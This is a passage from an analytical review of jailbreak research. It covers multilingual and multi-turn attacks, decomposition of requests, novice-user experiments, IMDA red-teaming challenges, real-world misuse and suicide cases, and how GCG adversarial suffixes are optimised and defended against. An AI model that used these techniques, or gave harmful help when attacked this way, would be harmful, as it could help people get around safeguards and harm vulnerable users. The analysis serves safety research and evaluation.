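Other results in the paper suggest that much of the gain did come from the extra tries. When Chan and colleagues asked all three questions in a single language, the most successful language had a success rate of 43.5%, compared with 43.0% for English. A user would therefore have gained almost nothing by moving the whole attack into Zulu or Thai. The benefit appeared only when the attack could choose among replies in different languages. The table gives the results for each language.

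| Language of all three questions | Requests answered without a refusal | Actionability | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 0.440 | 0.569 |
| Chinese | 82.0% | 0.425 | 0.552 |
| Turkish | 86.0% | 0.406 | 0.588 |
| Ukrainian | 84.5% | 0.324 | 0.516 |
| Thai | 83.0% | 0.404 | 0.567 |
| Zulu | 88.5% | 0.331 | 0.492 |

GPT-4o refused least often in Zulu, but its Zulu answers were also the least informative and among the least actionable. The selection models chose the English reply 39.1% of the time and the Zulu reply 11.7%. If replies in all six languages had been equally good, each would have been chosen about 16.7% of the time. Still, about six in ten of the chosen replies came from a language other than English, so the translations did contribute.

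In one comparison, mixing languages seems to help without any selection, but two figures cast doubt on this. When Chan and colleagues picked one of the six replies to each question at random, the attack succeeded on 49.5% of requests. Only 1.5% of these randomly assembled answers contained a refusal, compared with 11.5% to 18% of the answers in any single language. Random picks from the same replies should have contained refusals about as often, so Chan and colleagues may have removed the refusals before picking, which would again give the attacker extra tries. The best of the 216 fixed assignments of languages to the three questions succeeded on only 44.5% of requests, although it should have done at least about as well as a random one.

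How far do refusals in different languages coincide? If they were independent, the chance that a request would meet a refusal in all six languages would be

$$0.18 \times 0.18 \times 0.14 \times 0.155 \times 0.17 \times 0.115 \approx 0.000014$$

or about once in 70,000 requests. In the experiment, 3 of the 200 requests got no full answer. This looks like strong evidence that some questions draw refusals in every language. However, when Chan and colleagues chose the replies with knowledge of their final scores, every request got an answer without a refusal. The three failures may therefore be cases in which the selection models kept a refusal although a better reply was available. The calculation also shows how little retrying it takes to get past refusals at these rates. Two independent tries in English would reduce 18% to about 3%.

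The two results for three English questions also differ in how often GPT-4o refused. It answered 61.0% of requests without refusing in the comparison of different numbers of languages, and 82.0% in the comparison of single languages. Chan and colleagues do not explain this difference, although the conditions should be the same and greedy decoding should have made the replies nearly identical. The main table is less affected, because the success rate was 43.0% in the first comparison and at most 43.5% in the second. But it remains unclear how often GPT-4o refused in English, and therefore how many refusals the other languages could have prevented.

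Experiments on other models confirm that extra tries can have a large effect. In one test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 7B answered 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each, in unchanged English and with no jailbreak. The stricter judge found no successes in the paper's main test, which used each request once, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent and judging errors add up over so many tries.

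The same paper shows that an attack using several languages can appear to succeed when the attacker has obtained nothing. Requests were translated into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and only the best of the four replies was counted. On three small models, the success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under the stricter judge. In a manual review of the 50 replies that a scoring model had picked out for one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. Chan and colleagues' results are unlikely to be this inflated, because GPT-4o understands these languages better and they used a stricter judge than a list of phrases.

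Whether the languages work as weak points or as extra tries matters little to a user, because translation websites are free and six languages provide six replies either way. It matters a lot to a developer, because better refusal training in Zulu would do little against an attack that could get the same benefit from six English wordings.

### Five turns in seven languages

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, tested conversations in which the model received the earlier turns along with each new message. A language model played the user. It wrote each message in English after reading an English translation of the conversation so far, and a translation program translated the messages and replies in both directions. Each conversation lasted five turns. Of the opening messages, 117 came from human red-teamers and 178 from MultiJail,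 and language models wrote the other 1,190 in imitation of the human ones.

The targets were four Llama 3 models, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the English version of each conversation for any unsafe reply. The table shows the averages for all six models in per cent.

| Language | Unsafe first reply | Unsafe reply within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6 | 40.9 |
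| Spanish | 22.8 | 44.7 |
| French | 24.4 | 48.5 |
| German | 27.7 | 53.0 |
| Arabic | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| Hindi | 38.3 | 65.8 |
| Japanese | 42.2 | 71.1 |

In their abstract, Singhania and colleagues write that the models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English, and up to 195% more vulnerable in other languages. Both figures are relative increases for four of the models, excluding the two smallest. In English, the rate for these four rose 15 percentage points, from 21% at the first turn to 36% by the fifth. In Japanese, it rose from 34% to 62%, which is 195% above the first-turn rate in English.

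Turns and languages reinforced each other in this study. Going from one turn to five added 15 percentage points in English, and switching from English to Japanese added 13 points at the first turn. The observed rate for five turns in Japanese was 62%, compared with the 49% expected from adding the two effects and the roughly 58% expected from multiplying the relative increases.

The amount of training text cannot explain the order of the languages, since Japanese has far more text on the web than Hindi. These Llama models did worst in Japanese, which Meta did not officially support in them. Llama 3.1 8B, the safest of the six in English at 27.0%, had a rate of 65.4% in Japanese. Spanish and French made almost no difference for the largest models, and Llama 3.1 70B had a slightly lower rate in both than in English.

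The increase over five turns does not prove that longer conversations weaken a model's refusals. A conversation counted as a success if any reply up to that point was unsafe, so the rate could not fall from one turn to the next. Five independent tries with a 21% chance each would produce at least one unsafe reply in 69% of conversations, well above the 36% that Singhania and colleagues found.

Averaged over all models and languages, 29% of conversations began with a refusal, and only 6.6% of these contained an unsafe reply by the fifth turn. The overall figures imply that about 74% of the other conversations did. Singhania and colleagues suggest that an initial refusal makes later success harder because it stays in the conversation history. The refused openings were probably also the most obviously harmful, which would lower their success rate regardless of the history. Crescendo removes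 refused messages from the history, so they can't affect later turns.

The attacker in these tests was told to keep the conversation within a category, such as misinformation or animal abuse, and any unsafe reply counted as a success. A user who wants a specific answer has a harder task, because the reply must be useful as well as unsafe. On average, the first reply was already unsafe in 30.5% of conversations, so in many cases there was no refusal to overcome.

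The choice of judge affected the results more than the language did. When Llama Guard 3 replaced Claude as the judge, the rates were four to five times lower, although languages with non-Latin alphabets still had the worst rates. Singhania and colleagues read some of the replies themselves and concluded that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe ones, whereas Song and colleagues had found it too strict. The comparison between languages is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

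### Native speakers and machine translation

Marx and Dunaiski got a different result with African languages. They started with the same 537 successful jailbreak conversations as Ha and colleagues, and used Google Translate to translate the user's messages into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and then back into English. They compared the back-translated messages with the originals on three standard measures of translation quality, and kept only the 55 conversations that scored well above average on all three.

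The researchers sent the 55 scripts to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, one message at a time, without adapting them to the models' replies. In a second experiment, native speakers corrected the first message and then continued the conversation themselves. They could send up to ten messages and had the first few messages of the English original as a guide. Each language had three speakers, except Kiswahili, which had one. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a harmful response.

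| Language | Fixed script, seven models | Human speakers, three models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

Single translated requests succeeded far less often than multi-turn attacks. With 47 prompts from MultiJail, only DeepSeek exceeded a 10% success rate in any language, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The two experiments used different requests, which may explain part of the gap. But a gap this large is consistent with the results for Speak Easy, where splitting a request also raised success far more than translating it.

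With the fixed scripts, jailbreaks succeeded more often in English than in any other language tested. The success rate in Afrikaans was close to that in English, but the rate in isiXhosa was 27 percentage points lower. The models also produced more nonsense and irrelevant replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which suggests they had trouble understanding the messages rather than simply refusing more firmly.

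Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such an attack works. Their main evidence is that success rose when people took over from the translation program. But it also rose by 15.3 points in English, where nobody translated anything, compared with 12.3 in isiXhosa and 12.7 in isiZulu. Only Afrikaans gained more, at 20.0. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. The correlation of about 0.9 between translation quality and success isn't conclusive either, because Marx and Dunaiski probably calculated it from the averages for a few languages. Such a high value is very unlikely for individual conversations that either succeed or fail.

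The two columns of the table differ in other ways too. The human speakers tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, while the scripts were also run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model. Without Claude, the English script would have succeeded in about 76% of runs instead of 72.7%. The speakers could also send up to ten messages, and they stopped and recorded a success when they judged a reply harmful. Those who had already sent many messages may have judged leniently.

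The original conversations were also ones that professional red-teamers had already made work in English. The 72.7% rate therefore measures how well proven attacks carry over to other models, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary person's new attempt would succeed. Keeping only the tenth or so of conversations that survived translation best probably also favoured plain, simple messages.

Success rates varied widely among individual speakers of isiZulu (29.2% to 78.8%) and isiXhosa (36.7% to 74.1%), but the three Afrikaans speakers all had rates between 86.7% and 91.0%. The breakdown by model contains only 9 to 26 conversations per language. For isiXhosa and isiZulu, its figures work out to exactly the most successful speaker's rate, so it may describe only that person.

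Marx and Dunaiski also contradict themselves on some totals. The overall rate for human speakers is 75.8% in the abstract and 77.1% in the conclusion, while a simple average of the five languages is 72.1%. The conclusion gives gains of 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, more than twice those in the results table. These errors don't change the broad pattern, but they make comparisons that depend on a few percentage points unreliable. The seven models are also old, all released before GPT-5.

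### When another language gets in the way

Using other languages helped the attacker in the Amazon-hosted tests of Singhania and colleagues but was a hindrance in those of Marx and Dunaiski. One possible explanation is that switching from English can make the model less likely to refuse but can also make its answer worse. The first effect matters most when the model would often refuse in English, and the second when it handles the other language poorly.

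*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) offers evidence for this explanation from a different kind of attack, which relies on the structure of the prompt. In English, the attack succeeded in almost all attempts on requests about financial abuse, and using Hindi or Arabic lowered its success. The authors argue that the attack had already overcome the refusal, so changing the language did little except make the answers vaguer and less complete. The stronger model also often ignored the instruction to use another language. On the financial requests, it replied in English in 78% to 89% of cases for Spanish and Arabic. The authors think the multilingual instruction prompted extra refusals in these cases.

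Speak Easy fits this pattern, since GPT-4o still refused some of the three-part requests in English and replies in other languages could fill the gaps. Marx and Dunaiski's scripts, by contrast, already worked in most English runs, so when they were translated into isiXhosa and isiZulu, the model's poorer comprehension outweighed any gain in compliance that translation could bring. This is an interpretation, because no study varied both the strength of the English refusals and the model's command of the language.

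*TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests for African languages, also points to comprehension as the main bottleneck. In its tests, adding a jailbreak method raised the success rate but did not eliminate replies that missed the point. Mixing English into the prompts made such replies less common, because the models understood more. A model that understands a request can also recognise that it should refuse, and the success rate rose for some combinations of model and language but stayed level or fell for others.

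Attackers gain no consistent advantage from using lower-resource languages against newer models either. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents, which can use software tools as well as write text. An automated attacker adopted a harmless-looking role, split each harmful task into stages, and adapted its messages to the agent's replies. It could try up to ten plans of ten turns each, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu or Telugu.

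Their analysis deals with the problem of extra tries more carefully than the other studies. Let S be the number of the first plan that succeeds. For each language x, they estimate

$$h(s \mid x) = \Pr(S = s \mid S \ge s,\, x)$$

which is the chance that plan s succeeds when all earlier plans have failed. Suppose the first plan works for 30% of tasks and the second works for 20% of the remaining ones. The attacker has then succeeded on 44% of tasks after two plans, but h(2) is only 20%. Talokar and colleagues compare this chance between languages for the same task and the same number of earlier failures. A language therefore can't look weaker merely because the attacker tried more often in it.

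With this method, they found that neither the success rate nor the completion of harmful tasks rose consistently as the languages became less well resourced. Using several turns did help. In English, Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 out of 100 for completing harmful tasks after a single prompt and 72.7 when the attacker could use up to ten plans, although the multi-turn attacker again had many more tries. An agent must use its tools correctly to complete a task, so poor command of Telugu or Urdu may hold it back more than it would in a chat. Speak Easy's mixture of languages might therefore still help against the same models when they only answer questions.

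## Whether ordinary users can do it

Ordinary users lack two kinds of help that attackers had in these experiments. In most experiments, a program wrote the attacker's messages, following a plan that researchers had worked out beforehand. The native speakers who worked with Marx and Dunaiski wrote their own messages, but they had the opening of a successful English conversation to guide them.

### What "no technical skill" covers

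Calling an attack non-technical can mean that the user writes no code, doesn't know how language models work, has never seen a published jailbreak, has no expertise in the subject, or makes no unusual effort. A user may fit some of these descriptions but not others. For example, a chemist who has never programmed can check an answer about chemistry, which a teenager who has read many jailbreak forums may be unable to do.

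Coding skill is the easiest of these to do without, because a chat window accepts plain text. Knowing how models work helps in less obvious ways. A user who knows that replies are partly random will resend a refused message, and one who knows that the model rereads the whole conversation will edit the message or start a new chat to keep the refusal out of the history. The automated version of Crescendo did both, so its success rates apply to users who would do the same.

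Users can copy published jailbreaks that they could not have written themselves. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and other websites and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Depending on the type of prompt, the models failed to refuse between 20% and 29% of the time. Four prompts worked more than half the time on average across the three models. A user could copy one of those four without understanding it, but someone who knows where to find them is no longer the ordinary user the claim describes.

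Subject expertise matters most for decomposition, because the user has to know which parts to ask about. Crescendo reached its highest success rates in tests that allowed far more messages than most people would send after a refusal.

### Carrying out Speak Easy by hand

Chan and colleagues designed Speak Easy to simulate a non-expert, but no lay person carried it out. After splitting the request, a user working by hand would have to translate 15 messages and their replies, send 18 messages in all, and compare six replies to each question. This requires patience, but no code or knowledge of a model's internals. Few people would go to this trouble unless they already believed that it works.

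The attack uses two selection models, each trained on 27,000 pairs of replies, in place of the user's judgement. A lay person might choose less well, but this would probably make little difference. When Chan and colleagues replaced the selection models with random choice, the mean HarmScore fell only from 0.779 to 0.723 and the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. They may have removed refusals before choosing at random, but an ordinary user could do that too.

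The splitting is harder to replace. In the experiment, the target model did it using the researchers' worked examples. A lay user would have to write the questions himself or work out how to get the model to write them. Splitting accounted for most of the attack's success, so the researchers supplied the most important part of the work. The experiment shows that an attack can succeed without code or access to the model's internals, but it doesn't test whether someone who has never heard of jailbreaks would find these steps.

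### An experiment with 92 people

Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people without special training tried to jailbreak a model. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth, 59 of them aged 18 to 25, and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They classed the 46 who answered 1 to 5 as novices and the 46 who answered 6 to 10 as experts. All 92 had used ChatGPT before. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples.

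Everyone had the same task, which was to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Participants could try as often as they liked, stop whenever they wanted, and received a $15 gift card. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half had to work without a language model. Human annotators gave each reply a score from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. If s_i is the score of a participant's i-th reply, the two measures of success were

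$$\text{maximum gain} = \max_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{accumulated success} = \sum_i s_i$$

The maximum is closer to what an attacker cares about, because he needs only one good answer. Both measures tend to rise with the number of attempts, so they reflect persistence as well as skill.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, as did 11 of the experts, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these attempts failed too. These approaches required the least thought, and none worked even on a model that is now several generations old.

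Some novices then found wordings that worked, though they had seen no examples. Several of them presented the story as necessary for somebody's safety, a pattern that Yu and colleagues had not found among the 448 published prompts. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The novices' prompts were more varied than those of the experts, who tended to reuse names and phrases from known jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts, or 95.3%, imitated existing prompts to some degree, but 41 of the 46 experts is 89%, so one of the figures must be wrong.

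The experiment shows that inexperienced people can jailbreak a model, but that experience helps. According to the paper's abstract, users often succeeded regardless of their expertise. In the results, however, experts were more likely to reach scores of 2 and 3 and generally had higher totals, while some novices got only refusals.

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in maximum gain between participants with and without help from ChatGPT (t = −1.4373, p = 0.1159, against a threshold of 0.1). The reported p-value doesn't match the t-statistic, which with 92 participants gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.15, but the difference isn't significant either way. With only 46 people in each condition, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nine participants began by asking ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. It more readily wrote parts of a prompt or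 rephrased one, so some participants in effect used decomposition to get help with the jailbreak itself.

The task was also one of the easier ones. In the same researchers' tests of published prompts, models failed to refuse requests for misinformation between 31% and 40% of the time, compared with 20% to 29% for all requests. Anyone can also judge whether a fake news story is believable without subject expertise, whereas a novice who wanted technical instructions would have had to judge an answer he didn't understand.

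Participants also made a considerable effort. The researchers later used 766 failed attempts from these sessions to test an automated method of rewriting prompts, an average of more than eight per participant. Participants knew that a jailbreak was possible and that the purpose of the session was to find one. A user at home might give up at the first refusal, although someone who wanted the content badly might keep trying for longer than a volunteer. Some of the novices also knew something about jailbreaks, since a person who rated their knowledge at 5 out of 10 still counted as a novice.

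The researchers told participants to put each query in a separate conversation so that earlier exchanges would not influence later replies. Gradual steering depends on that influence, so this is the most important limitation for the claim about conversations. The experiment also didn't examine the use of several languages. Its results cover single messages and repeated attempts, and provide no direct evidence about multi-turn or multilingual attacks.

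One participant suggested gradual steering in the follow-up survey. Yu and colleagues tried it in a limited test, but it failed halfway, when the requests became more harmful. Since Crescendo works on the same principle and often succeeded against the stronger GPT-4, they may have tried too few conversations. Or success may depend on details such as letting the model supply the harmful words and removing refusals from the history. In that case, a user could think of gradual steering without help and still fail to carry it out.

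Most of the biology novices who worked on problems in the field with models from 2025 reported little difficulty with the safeguards, even though these models were much stronger than GPT-3.5. But these were their own impressions, and some may never have asked a question the models were trained to refuse.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, has organised two exercises in which people from many countries tested models in their own languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers the first, held in late 2024, and its *Challenge Report* (2026) covers the second, held in January 2026. The table compares the in-person parts of both exercises with the experiment on novices and experts.

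| | Yu and colleagues | IMDA, 2024 | IMDA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 ChatGPT users, half of them self-rated novices | 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology | More than 80 specialists, some in AI or cybersecurity |
| Preparation | An explanation of jailbreaks, without examples | Prompting strategies and sample prompts | A practical session on attack methods |
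| Goal | A fake news story | Culturally biased replies | A secret hidden in a simulated app |
| Models | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION v3 | Gemma 3 27B and SEA-LION v4 |
| Languages | Not part of the experiment | English and eight regional languages | English and a regional language for each of 14 countries |

Most participants in 2024 were not AI experts, and IMDA told them to write as a well-meaning user would and to avoid tricks. They asked, for example, which region of a country has the prettiest people, and flagged replies they considered biased. Annotators agreed with them on 1,335 of 2,209 flagged replies. In a later online round with 308 participants, annotators agreed on 1,887 of 3,104.

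A single message was enough in 86.1% of the accepted cases from the in-person round, but the rules encouraged short attempts, so this figure doesn't show that longer conversations add little. IMDA urged participants to use no more than three messages per attempt and awarded three points for a success with one message, two points with two, and one point with three. It wanted single messages because they are easier to turn into an automated test.

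Annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA calls these percentages success rates, but participants flagged only replies they thought were biased, so the totals leave out most failed attempts. Staff affiliated with IMDA assessed the English replies, while an annotator from each country assessed those in its regional language, so a stricter standard in English could produce the gap between the two rates. IMDA also warns that the participants' command of each language affected the results.

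A biased answer to an innocent question also isn't a jailbreak, because the user hasn't asked for anything the developer trained the model to refuse. The 2024 challenge shows that people who don't specialize in AI can easily find faults in a model's replies in their own languages, but not that they could get past a refusal.

The 2026 challenge was closer to an attack. Each participant had three hours in total to get seven simulated apps to reveal a secret, once in English and once in a regional language, in either order. IMDA sorted the attempts into four types and calculated success rates from all of them, including failures.

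| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry (the app misses the intent in a particular wording or language) | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Token sensitivity (unusual characters or encodings get past a check) | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social and cultural bypasses (appeals to authority, politeness or local customs) | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Instructional displacement (another task conceals the request) | 46.28% | 47.25% |

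The figures only partly support the report in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that the apps were "far more secure" in English. The regional languages made a large difference only to attacks that used unusual characters or encodings, which are the least like ordinary conversation. Disguising the request as part of another task worked equally well in English and the regional languages, and social appeals worked better in English. Even in English, close to half of the attempts succeeded for two types of attack.

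IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary of the same event, includes a more dramatic comparison. One participant spent 1.09 hours and used 58 techniques to get an app to reveal its secret in English. The same app revealed it immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer. This is one person's experience with one app, and if he tried English first, he already knew what to look for when he switched to Khmer.

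The app's poor Khmer may also have mattered in a way that wouldn't apply to a chat product with an English system prompt. In another example from the challenge, the app's standing instructions to keep its password secret were in Khmer too, so the model may have misunderstood those instructions rather than the user's message. The prompts in that example also differed in content, because the English one asked for hints and the Khmer one presented the request as a language lesson.

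After quickly solving the easy tasks in Vietnamese, participants from Vietnam sent Vietnamese prompts to apps built for other regional languages, such as Malay. This didn't work nearly as well. IMDA concludes that each language has its own weaknesses. If so, a user can't assume a foreign language will be a weak point just because it was one elsewhere.

All participants solved at least one task in English and one in their regional language, but only six solved all seven in both. The participants were invited specialists who had just attended a training session, so untrained users would presumably have solved fewer. Keeping a password secret is also a different problem from refusing a harmful request, because only the app's instructions protect the password, whereas developers train models extensively to refuse help with crimes.

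### Evidence from chat logs

Recorded conversations show what people do when no researcher has given them a task. Chan and colleagues justify the design of Speak Easy partly with such records. They cite the share of WildChat conversations that are not in English and reproduce two exchanges found with WildVis, a tool for browsing large collections of chats. In one, a user begins with a general question about drugs and gradually moves towards asking which would be suitable for suicide. In the other, a model gives a user instructions in Spanish for drug abuse.

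The two exchanges show that people approach harmful subjects over several turns and ask about them in languages other than English, but not that either user was trying to get around a safeguard. The Spanish speaker may simply have been writing in his own language, without ever having been refused in English. Chan and colleagues describe the first user's request as malicious, but a person who asks about suicide may be in distress and intend no harm to anyone else. Speak Easy also combines several languages in one conversation, which neither user did.

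Nearly half of WildChat is not in English, which shows that multilingual use is common across users. This evidence has a similar limitation, because the share could be just as high if each user wrote in only one language. Far fewer people ask the same question in six languages and compare the replies, and the share of non-English chats doesn't measure how many do.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not substantially more complex than ordinary conversations on several measures. The largest differences were between collections from the same kind of user, rather than between jailbreak communities and the general public. The researchers conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal conversation, and that there is no arms race in complexity.

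This fits the idea that a jailbreak needs no elaborate prompt. Yu and colleagues also found only a weak correlation, about 0.21, between the length of a published prompt and its success rate, so length accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. But the complexity of a text is a poor measure of the skill behind it. A person needs no skill to copy a complicated prompt from a forum. A message as simple as "And in winter?" can get a precise answer because of the questions before it, and working out which simple questions to ask, and in what order, may be the difficult part.

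The same study found that the replies of newer models were much less toxic, although users kept trying about as often as before. The study interprets this as a sign that safeguards are improving. That is plausible, but toxicity scores measure insults and hateful language better than they measure dangerous help. Polite, well-organised instructions for a crime could have a low toxicity score.

### Deliberate misuse and distressed users

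The other source of evidence about ordinary users is reports of real harm, which cover two very different situations. In deliberate misuse, a person looks for a way to get the model's help with something harmful. In a long conversation with a distressed user, the model's answers may become less safe even though the user isn't trying to bypass its safeguards.

Yu and colleagues based their fake-news task on what they call the first known arrest for using ChatGPT to create fake news. Chan and colleagues cite a January 2025 NPR report in which police said that a man who exploded a Cybertruck in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT in planning the explosion. An arrest and a police statement are only allegations. These cases show that people without an evident background in AI use chat models in the course of crimes, but they don't show that the users had to overcome a refusal. Many questions that help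 with a crime are also ordinary ones, which ChatGPT may have answered as it would for anyone.

The best-known report of the other kind concerns a teenager named Adam who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't distinguish referrals to a crisis line from encouragement, so it doesn't show when or how often the safeguards failed.

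In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards are more reliable in common, short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company wrote that ChatGPT might, for example, correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

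A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, and it can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. The statement is good evidence that a long conversation can weaken safeguards without any skill from the user. It is less direct evidence that ordinary users can jailbreak a model on purpose. A distressed user may talk for hours because he wants company, and he isn't trying to make the safeguards fail. An attacker wants a particular piece of help, has to steer the conversation to it, and needs the answer to be correct.

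In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI has since reported training the model to recognise distress, sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. A break reminder could help someone who is upset but would hardly stop someone determined to get an answer.

Other changes affect both groups. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. Decomposition is hard to detect for the same reason. In 2026, OpenAI reported on short summaries that give ChatGPT safety-relevant context. In its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These percentages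 don't show how often the model still failed.

The summaries can contain mistakes. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could make an innocent user look dangerous or hide a real warning sign. OpenAI also reports that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests the added context did little harm to everyday conversations.

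### Successes without the failures

Measuring how easily ordinary users can jailbreak a model requires knowing how many tried and failed, but most sources record only the successes. Someone who finds a surprising way around a refusal may post it on a forum, while people who give up after one refusal have no reason to tell anyone. Yu and colleagues removed prompts that forum users had voted down, which made sense for studying effective prompts but excluded even more of the failures. News reports are more biased still, because journalists usually learn of a conversation only after something has gone wrong.

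The size of the user base makes it even harder to tell from reported cases how easily ordinary users can jailbreak a model. Yu and colleagues give a figure of 1.8 billion visits to ChatGPT's website per month at the time of their study. If one visit in a million had led to a successful jailbreak, there would have been 1,800 a month, enough for a steady stream of stories. A method that works for nearly everyone but that few people try could produce the same number of stories, so counting cases can't distinguish between the two.

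Some successes also go unreported. A person who gets real help with a fraud will not usually publish the conversation, and the victim may never learn that a model wrote the message. Reported cases can therefore understate total misuse while exaggerating how often attempts succeed.

Experiments avoid this problem when they record every attempt, as Yu and colleagues did. Companies could in principle do the same with their own logs by finding the conversations in which a user sought something harmful and counting how many ended in a useful answer. A search for refusals or suspicious words would find the 39 novices who asked directly and failed, but it would probably miss a user who split his request into harmless questions and was never refused.

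## Comparison with gradient-based and prompt-engineering attacks

If technical attacks work much better than conversation, a developer could reasonably worry less about ordinary users. Chan and colleagues compared Speak Easy with two technical attacks: GCG, which calculates its input from a model's parameters, and TAP, in which one language model rewrites prompts to get past another. Users without technical skill can also copy jailbreak texts written by people who have it.

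### GCG: calculating a suffix

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix that makes a refusal less likely. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain how to fold a paper boat. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to fold a paper boat". After such an opening, the model will probably give the instructions.

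The algorithm minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where x_{1:n} is the whole input, including the suffix, x* is the wanted opening of H tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives to that opening. At a probability of 1% the loss is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1. The opening repeats the request for a reason. If the algorithm aimed only for the word "Sure", it might find a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

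The search is hard because the algorithm can't adjust a token by a small amount, only replace it with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single replacements, too many to test at every step. GCG narrows them down as follows:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would lower it.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions.
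3. It picks 512 of these replacements at random and runs the model on each to find the exact loss.
4. It makes the best replacement and starts again.

A run of 500 rounds tests 256,000 suffixes. The attacker needs the model's parameters, a computer that can run the model, and the ability to use research code. To get a suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and, in some runs, for several models. Anyone can then paste the finished suffix into a chat window.

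A suffix works best on the model used to calculate it. One calculated on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to that model. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on one model and uses it on another. A single suffix prepared on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 1.8% to Claude 2. When a request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Running the algorithm for longer didn't always help, because the suffixes eventually became too closely fitted to the models used to prepare them.

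GCG prompts transferred less well in later tests. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tried 50 GCG prompts optimized on Vicuna against other models. None worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, and only four worked on GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's updates to its models reduced the transfer.

GCG suffixes are also easy to spot, because they usually look like a jumble of unrelated words and symbols. A filter can measure this with perplexity,

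$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

which is high when a language model finds each token hard to predict from the ones before it. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and a GCG suffix a very high one. However, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a 2023 finding that a filter based on perplexity alone raises many false alarms. Code, web addresses and mathematics may set it off too, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A message in Zulu might do the same if the filter's own model has seen little Zulu.

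The suffixes are also fragile. The survey describes SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to the input and reduces GCG's success rate to below 1%. An ordinary question would usually still be understandable with a few characters changed.

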